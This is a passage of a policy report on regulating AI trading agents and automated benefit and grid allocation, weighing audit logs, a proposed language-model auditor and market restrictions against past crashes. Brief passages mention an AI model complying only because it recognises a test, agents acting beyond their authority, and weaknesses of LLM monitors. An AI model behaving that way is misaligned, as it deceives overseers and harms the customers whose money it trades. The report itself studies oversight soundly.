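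A permanent log conflicts with privacy, especially for medical and benefit records. One answer is to publish only the codes, keep the details encrypted elsewhere, and destroy the key when the law or the patient requires it. The codes remain and the chain still works, but nobody can read the file. The firm must also destroy or replace the batch's key, because anyone who has it could regenerate the keys for single events. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European privacy law. Destroying a key too early would also destroy evidence that a patient needs for an appeal.

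Then somebody has to read the records. As with approving orders, people have time only for a sample and the cases that a loss or complaint brings to their attention. A warning in a log has no effect if nobody reads it, as happened with 97 e-mails at Knight Capital.

Ren and colleagues propose using a language model as an assistant auditor. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare the agent's books with the broker's. The model would have read-only access to all this, and it would flag suspicious decisions and draft findings that cite specific entries. A person would check those entries before signing. Ren and colleagues want the auditor to come from a different model family than the agent, though the two may still share blind spots.

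The proposal is still a design without test results, and related evidence is mixed. In one simulation of financial compliance, language models monitoring for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, their detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler program trained on labelled examples did better. Ren and colleagues suggest testing an AI auditor by planting known faults in an agent's records, counting how many affected decisions it finds, and checking whether it finds any that ordinary software misses.

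## Arguments for and against restricting these systems

Decision records help people understand a failure after it happens, while restrictions are meant to prevent failures by limiting what a system may do, who may run it or how trading works. The case for restricting AI trading has four premises.

1. AI trading systems can fail faster than people can react.
2. Much of the loss falls on people who do not run the systems.
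3. One firm's controls cannot show what all firms' systems are doing together.
4. A restriction would prevent more harm than it caused.

Almost all the evidence comes from older, fixed-rule programs, because so few firms let AI agents trade. This evidence applies to AI agents only to the extent that they would behave like those programs.

### Fast failures, outsiders and blind spots

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault, so people can be too slow to stop a failing program. One reply is that automatic limits act as quickly as the programs they control, as a hard limit on Citigroup's whole basket would have done in 2022. But a limit helps only if someone foresaw the kind of failure, set the limit at a sensible level and connected it to the orders, a step Knight had not taken.

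People also cause crashes without computers. American share prices fell by about 13 percent on 28 October 1929 and by another 12 percent the next day. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index fell 5.7 percent, then regained most of the loss the following day, much as in a flash crash. The crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 percent, is a mixed case because some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy with fixed rules that call for selling more as prices fall. Replacing programs with people would therefore not end crashes. Speed may still make them worse, since traders had only a few minutes to think in May 2010, compared with a night in 1962.

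The small investors whose stop-loss orders sold at very low prices in 2010 had nothing to do with the programs that moved the market. But the exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and investors who did not trade that afternoon had no lasting losses because prices recovered. Knight also bore most of the cost of its own fault.

A firm's own losses give it a good reason to be careful, but only up to the amount of money it has. Suppose a firm with $50 million runs an agent that could cost other people $300 million. Even if a court held the firm liable for all of it, the firm would be bankrupt after paying $50 million, so the other $250 million gives its owners no financial reason to spend more on safety.

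*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of Britain's FCA, supports the point about blind spots. It argues that many firms depend on the same few suppliers, that automation lets harm spread between them, and that complexity hides the harm as it builds up. Someone who examines one firm at a time will not see any of this.

The risk that many funds will sell at once is at least as strong an argument for monitoring the whole market as for restricting individual participants. If 100 funds each need a manager's approval to sell, all 100 managers may give it after reading the same headline.

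### What algorithmic trading did for investors

Whether a restriction would do more good than harm depends partly on what investors would lose. The best-known study of the benefits of algorithmic trading is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish new quotes automatically instead of by hand, starting with a few shares and adding the rest over about four months. The fresher quotes helped trading programs more than human traders, so the researchers could study the effect of algorithmic trading by comparing shares that had switched with shares that had not yet done so.

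Trading programs became more active in the shares that had changed. Spreads narrowed for large companies, but there was no clear effect for small ones. Share prices were generally rising at the time, and the researchers warned that the programs might be less helpful in a falling or turbulent market.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) tested this with data on very sharp price moves on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. When a single share moved sharply, high-frequency traders usually traded against the move, which would have softened it. When several shares moved sharply at once, the kind of event that worries central banks most, the same traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

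Small changes in trading costs add up. Suppose investors trade $500 billion of shares a day, and a restriction raises their costs by one hundredth of one percent of that amount. They would pay an extra $50 million a day, or $12.5 billion over a year of 250 trading days, which is about 27 times what Knight lost. This comparison overstates the restriction's cost to society, because some of the $12.5 billion would go to market makers as profit. It also leaves out the possibility of a crash much worse than any so far, in which prices did not recover and lenders failed. Nobody can estimate well how likely that is, so people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about the fourth premise.

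Investors already benefit from conventional trading algorithms and would lose something if a law removed them. The benefits of AI trading agents, which use learned models, are still mostly expected. According to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, better predictions help market makers avoid trading against better-informed traders. They can then quote narrower spreads and keep quoting in volatile periods when human traders would have withdrawn. The reasoning is plausible, but the study does not measure how much investors have saved. Restricting agents would do little harm today, though the harm would grow as firms came to rely on them.

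### The restrictions compared with known failures

A proposed restriction is easier to judge against a failure that has already happened.

| Restriction | Failure | What would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above a set size | Citigroup, 2022 | A second person who saw $444 billion would almost certainly have refused |
| Cap on autonomy | Crypto, October 2025 | Nothing, because liquidation engines follow fixed rules |
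| Registration of algorithms | May 2010 | A faster investigation of the same crash |
| Frequent batch auctions | May 2010 | Less reselling among fast traders, and perhaps slower sales by the fund's program |
| Speed bump | Knight Capital, 2012 | Nothing, because the fault lasted 45 minutes |
| Tax on share purchases | May 2010 | Very little, if designed like the French tax |
| Charge for changing orders | Sarao's spoofing | A high enough charge would have made it unprofitable |
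| Higher capital requirement | Knight Capital, 2012 | The same fault, but less danger of bankruptcy |
| Ban on AI trading agents | All of these | Probably nothing, because other causes explain each one |

Requiring human approval for orders above a set size works best against a single very large mistake. It would not have stopped Knight's router, which sent millions of small orders. It might not have stopped the fund's sale in May 2010 either, because people at the fund had already decided on it. An approver might have asked why the order had no minimum price, but only if they were looking for that problem.

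A cap on autonomy could let an AI agent recommend trades but not place them, or let it trade alone up to a daily total. Its value depends on what happens to trades above the cap. In the invented case of the port operator Halden, the agent's sale was worth about $125,000. A cap of $100,000 would have sent the sale to a manager, but a manager had approved it even without a cap, one second before it reached the broker. The cap would have been more useful for limiting the total damage from many small sales.

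### Registering algorithms

India has gone further than most countries in registering trading programs. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued rules for algorithmic trading by small investors and phased them in until April 2026. Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange. This avoids a weakness of European trade reports, in which each firm makes up its own codes.

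SEBI distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" ones, whose logic is hidden from the user. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A product built on a large language model seems to be a black box, but what counts as a change in its logic is less clear. If the model's supplier updates it every month, the provider might have to register the product again 12 times a year, or might decide that its own product had not changed.

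Small investors who write their own trading programs must register them only if they place more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. That made sense for conventional programs, whose speed is a fair guide to how much harm they can cause. But an AI agent that runs for 20 seconds and then sells all of someone's holdings would not have to be registered, because it places orders far more slowly than that.

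The American attempt was Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which the CFTC proposed in November 2015. It would have required trading firms with a direct electronic connection to a futures exchange to register, test their programs, maintain risk controls, and keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might not keep it safe. A 2016 revision required a special request for the code, but this did not satisfy the firms. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three general principles requiring exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading.

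Registration alone prevents few failures. Knight could have registered its router accurately and still failed to update one of its eight servers. But registration would give regulators the list they need to tell every user of a faulty model to switch it off. Source code would be less useful for an AI agent than it would have been for the programs of 2015. It would show how the agent connects to the market and what limits apply, but a language model's decisions depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

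### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can win the trade. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed ending this race for speed with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

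Suppose a market maker is offering 500 shares at $10.01 when news raises their value to $10.11. It tries to cancel the offer while three fast traders try to buy. If all four are equally quick, one of the traders' orders arrives before the cancellation three times out of four, and the market maker loses 10 cents a share, or $50. It charges everyone else a wider spread to cover such losses.

In a batch auction, the market maker's cancellation counts if it arrives at any time before the auction, so it usually loses nothing. Now suppose the news comes so late that it cannot cancel in time. The exchange has these orders:

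| Order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| First trader's bid | $10.10 | 500 |
| Second trader's bid | $10.09 | 500 |
| Third trader's bid | $10.08 | 500 |
| Market maker's old offer | $10.01 | 500 |

At $10.09, buyers want 1,000 shares and only 500 are for sale. At $10.10, they want exactly 500, so the auction price is $10.10. The market maker loses one cent a share, or $5, because the fast traders have to compete on price instead of speed.

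The race is expensive for investors. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including attempts to trade that came too late. They found that races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and estimated that ending them would lower investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent. Budish may have an interest in this result because he helped invent the remedy, but the data came from the exchange and a co-author worked at the FCA.

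That saving has little to do with crashes. An auction every tenth of a second gives new buyers hardly any more time to arrive, and it would not stop 100 funds from selling after the same headline. Auctions might have helped in May 2010 by giving fast traders less reason to pass contracts around within each interval. The fund's program would then have counted less volume and sold more slowly. Auctions would barely affect AI agents that take several seconds to decide. Exchanges can run batch auctions for whole markets. Taiwan's held one every five seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading.

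A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which gives it time to update the prices of some waiting orders before faster traders can take advantage of the old prices. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found that market quality improved overall after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a different kind of speed bump in 2015. It delayed orders that would trade immediately by one to three thousandths of a second, but did not delay certain orders that added to the book. This gave market makers time to withdraw their quotes when they saw a large trade begin elsewhere. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market as a result, but researchers at the Bank of Canada found no evidence that the change affected market-wide costs. The effects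 of a speed bump evidently depend on who has to wait. None of these studies examined whether speed bumps can stop a failure that lasts minutes.

### Taxes on trades and orders

France has taxed purchases of shares in its largest companies since August 2012, initially at 0.2 percent. Italy followed in March 2013 with a tax of about 0.1 percent on exchange trades. Supporters hoped the taxes would raise money and discourage short-term speculation, which they thought made prices less stable.

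Researchers who studied the French tax agree that trading fell, by roughly a tenth to a fifth. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk found no significant effect on volatility and little effect on most measures of liquidity. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that lower volume reduced liquidity somewhat, and that the tax did not improve the market by driving out traders who harm it. For Italy, Giuseppe Cappelletti, Giovanni Guazzarotti and Pietro Tommasino compared shares of companies just above the size threshold for the tax with shares of companies just below it. The taxed shares had wider spreads and more volatile prices.

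These results are poor evidence on whether a tax could restrain fast trading, because neither tax covers most of it. Both taxes apply to a buyer's net purchases over a day, so a firm that buys and sells the same number of shares before the close owes nothing. The fast traders of May 2010 ended most days with almost no holdings.

Both countries also tax some cancelled and changed orders. Italy charges 0.02 percent on orders that a firm changes or cancels within half a second, if they exceed 60 percent of its orders that day. France exempts market making, and its tax has raised almost no money.

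A charge on order changes would target spoofing better than a tax on trades. At $10 per change, a spoofer whose program changed its orders 20,000 times in a day would owe $200,000. But a market maker that changes its quotes 100 million times a day would owe $1 billion. Any workable charge must therefore be tiny, exempt market makers, or apply only to firms that execute a very small share of the orders they post.

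Even a small charge on trading messages can backfire. In April 2012, Canadian regulators began to bill brokers partly by the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency market makers became less active and spreads widened, so other investors bore part of the cost.

### Capital, liability and bans

Liability rules let firms use any system but make them pay for the harm it does. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took this view in a 2024 speech, in which he spoke personally. He argued that if a manager picks a very complex trading model over a simpler one, and the difference between the two causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". A manager could not then escape blame by saying that nobody understands neural networks.

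Liability has two weaknesses. First, the firm may not have enough money to cover the damage, as in the example of the firm with $50 million. A capital requirement that rises with the amount an agent may trade would help. Second, liability is hard to apply when many firms cause the harm together. If 40 funds each sell the same stock for a sensible reason and the price collapses, no fund has clearly done anything wrong, and a court would struggle to divide the loss.

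A ban on AI trading agents is the simplest restriction to describe. It would disrupt little now, because most professional trading does not use them, and a government could lift it once the evidence improved. But none of the known failures required an AI agent, so a ban would leave their causes in place. It would also prevent the small, supervised trials that could show whether agents are safe. If the traders in St. Clair's report are right that agentic trading is a long way off, there is time to run those trials first.

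Some small investors can already let AI assistants trade for them. Since June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts to trade and make payments within limits the customer sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants, and that FINRA has warned that agents can act beyond their authority. A restriction written for banks and hedge funds would not cover these customers, and although each of them trades little, thousands may use the same model.

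### Defining AI in a rule

Any restriction on AI has to specify which systems it covers. The SEC ran into this problem with a rule it proposed in July 2023 on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive analytics. For example, a trading app might learn which messages make customers trade more often, which earns the broker money but usually costs the customer. Firms would have had to eliminate such conflicts or neutralize their effect.

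The SEC's proposed rule on conflicts of interest covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment-related behaviour. Critics replied that this could include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, which did not resolve the conflicts. The rule concerned how firms treat their customers, so it would not have addressed market crashes.

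A narrower definition is easier to avoid. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A firm could train a neural network, record its outputs for 10 million market situations in a table, and trade from the table. The firm could argue that this program infers nothing because it only looks up answers that people had approved, yet it would make nearly the same trades as the network. Definitions based on autonomy can be too vague. AFM's definition of AI agents refers to "varying degrees of autonomy", which is accurate but doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs to qualify.

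Regulators could set limits on what a program may do, regardless of how it works. For example, a rule could bar any program from selling more than $5 million of shares in a day unless a person has approved the total. It would apply equally to a neural network, a lookup table and Waddell & Reed's simple algorithm. But a limit loose enough for a well-tested conventional program may be too loose for a new AI agent.

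### When trading moves elsewhere

Sweden began to tax share trades in 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. By 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London, according to the economist Steven Umlauf, and the government abolished the tax the following year. France and Italy avoided this mistake by taxing trades in their own companies' shares wherever the trades take place.

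A restriction on who may run an AI agent would be more like the Swedish tax, because a fund could avoid it by running its agent in another country. Rules that an exchange applies to every incoming order are harder to avoid, because they apply wherever the agent runs. But a fund could still trade a contract abroad that tracks the same share price. If that contract crashed, arbitrageurs would quickly spread the fall to the home market, as they did from Chicago to New York in 2010.

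Leaving these systems unrestricted can also drive trading away from public exchanges. The AFM warns that self-learning programs may get better at spotting large investors' orders and trading ahead of them. A pension fund that keeps paying more because programs recognize its purchases may move to private venues, where fewer people can see its orders. Prices on the public exchange would then reflect less of what investors know. The AFM is describing a possible future risk, though, and large investors were already hiding their orders long before AI.

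### What regulators and lawmakers want

Mills's review recommends keeping Britain's existing rules, which apply whatever technology a firm uses and make named senior managers accountable for each part of its business. The review covers consumer services, not trading, but it gives the fullest argument for this position. It drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm asked to change the rules on senior managers.

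The review sets out five roles for the person, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. According to the review, the managers' regime works well as long as the person makes the decision. Oversight becomes harder when the person only approves what AI has prepared, and firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control when the person only observes. Mills also doubts that full autonomy would fit the current framework or that the British public would accept it.

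The rules are therefore weakest for the systems that people most want to restrict. A senior manager who answers for an agent but cannot predict what it will do could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Mills proposes clearer guidance on the "reasonable steps" a manager must take, a plan for incidents that affect many firms at once, and AI tools that let the FCA look for patterns across firms. Firms' support for the current regime is weak evidence that it works, because they would have to pay for a stricter one.

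In April 2026 the Dutch regulator AFM predicted a mix of well-governed AI models and opaque or unstable ones. It proposed predictable, proportionate expectations for well-governed models and closer scrutiny for the others, which would give firms a reason to build systems that a regulator can understand. AFM also wants authorities to define who is accountable before firms deploy trading agents on a large scale, and it suggests that firms document model versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions.

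It is hard to decide which systems deserve trust. AFM notes that a model may comply because it recognizes a test. Such a model would then get lighter supervision when it needs closer supervision. Records of live trading are harder to fake, so they should probably count for more than tests before release.

British lawmakers and the Bank of England disagree about timing. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and guidance by the end of the year on how well senior managers must understand their systems. It also wanted the government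 to bring the main AI and cloud companies under direct financial oversight.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge, citing principles on model risk that the Bank wrote in 2023 with AI in mind, regular surveys of firms, and new work on agents in payments and markets. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but offered to add AI scenarios to the Bank's existing tests, without promising a separate one. The government had not yet designated any AI or cloud company. Breeden also reported that firms were not using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risks could grow quickly.

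The Bank of England had plainly done a lot of studying, but the letter contains no new limit on what an AI system may do in a market. Studying first is sensible while few agents trade, but it becomes risky if adoption is faster than lawmaking. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported that Breeden told central bankers in June to expect "more frequent technology surprises".

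American regulators were at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) described the agenda as a set of topics for discussion.

### The separate case for allocation

The argument for restricting programs that allocate benefits, care or organs rests on what an organization owes the people it refuses, not on the risk of market crashes. An investor who is offered a bad price can wait or sell to somebody else, and the buyer owes no explanation. A person who loses a disability benefit has nowhere else to apply, so she needs a reason she can check, someone with the power to reverse the decision, and assurance that people in the same position get the same answer.

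These duties hold even if a program makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Giving reasons also helps to correct mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 claims but give clear reasons, and claimants win 30 appeals, leaving 20 people wrongly refused. A program wrongly refuses only 30 claims but gives no usable reasons, so claimants win just five appeals. That leaves 25 people wrongly refused, five more than with the officials.

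One objection to restricting these systems is that officials also give poor reasons and treat similar people differently. A rule that sends every refusal to a person makes the outcome depend again on which examiner gets the file. Human review also takes longer, and for a claimant with no other income the delay may do more damage than a small risk of error. In organ allocation, a less accurate ranking can cost lives, so a patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate formula to a better explanation. But agencies can often avoid this choice by using a published formula for consistency and letting officials depart from it if they record their reasons.

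A good restriction for benefits is to let software approve claims on its own, but require an official to check the evidence before the agency refuses a claim or demands money back. The agency keeps paying during the check, including to some people who are not entitled, and can usually recover part of that money later. Australia's Robodebt scheme could not have operated under this rule if officials had actually checked payslips.

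The same restriction would be dangerous on a power grid, where relays have to disconnect customers before an official could read the request. Forbidding automatic disconnection could turn a local outage into a national one.

Before an emergency, people can still claim reasons and equal treatment from the grid operator. They can ask which districts lose power first, why, and whether the same ones always do. The answers affect safety as well as fairness. During a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to some natural-gas facilities that were missing from their lists of critical customers. Those facilities supplied fuel to power stations, so the cuts made the shortage worse. A public review of the lists the previous summer might have corrected the omissions, which nobody could have done during the storm.
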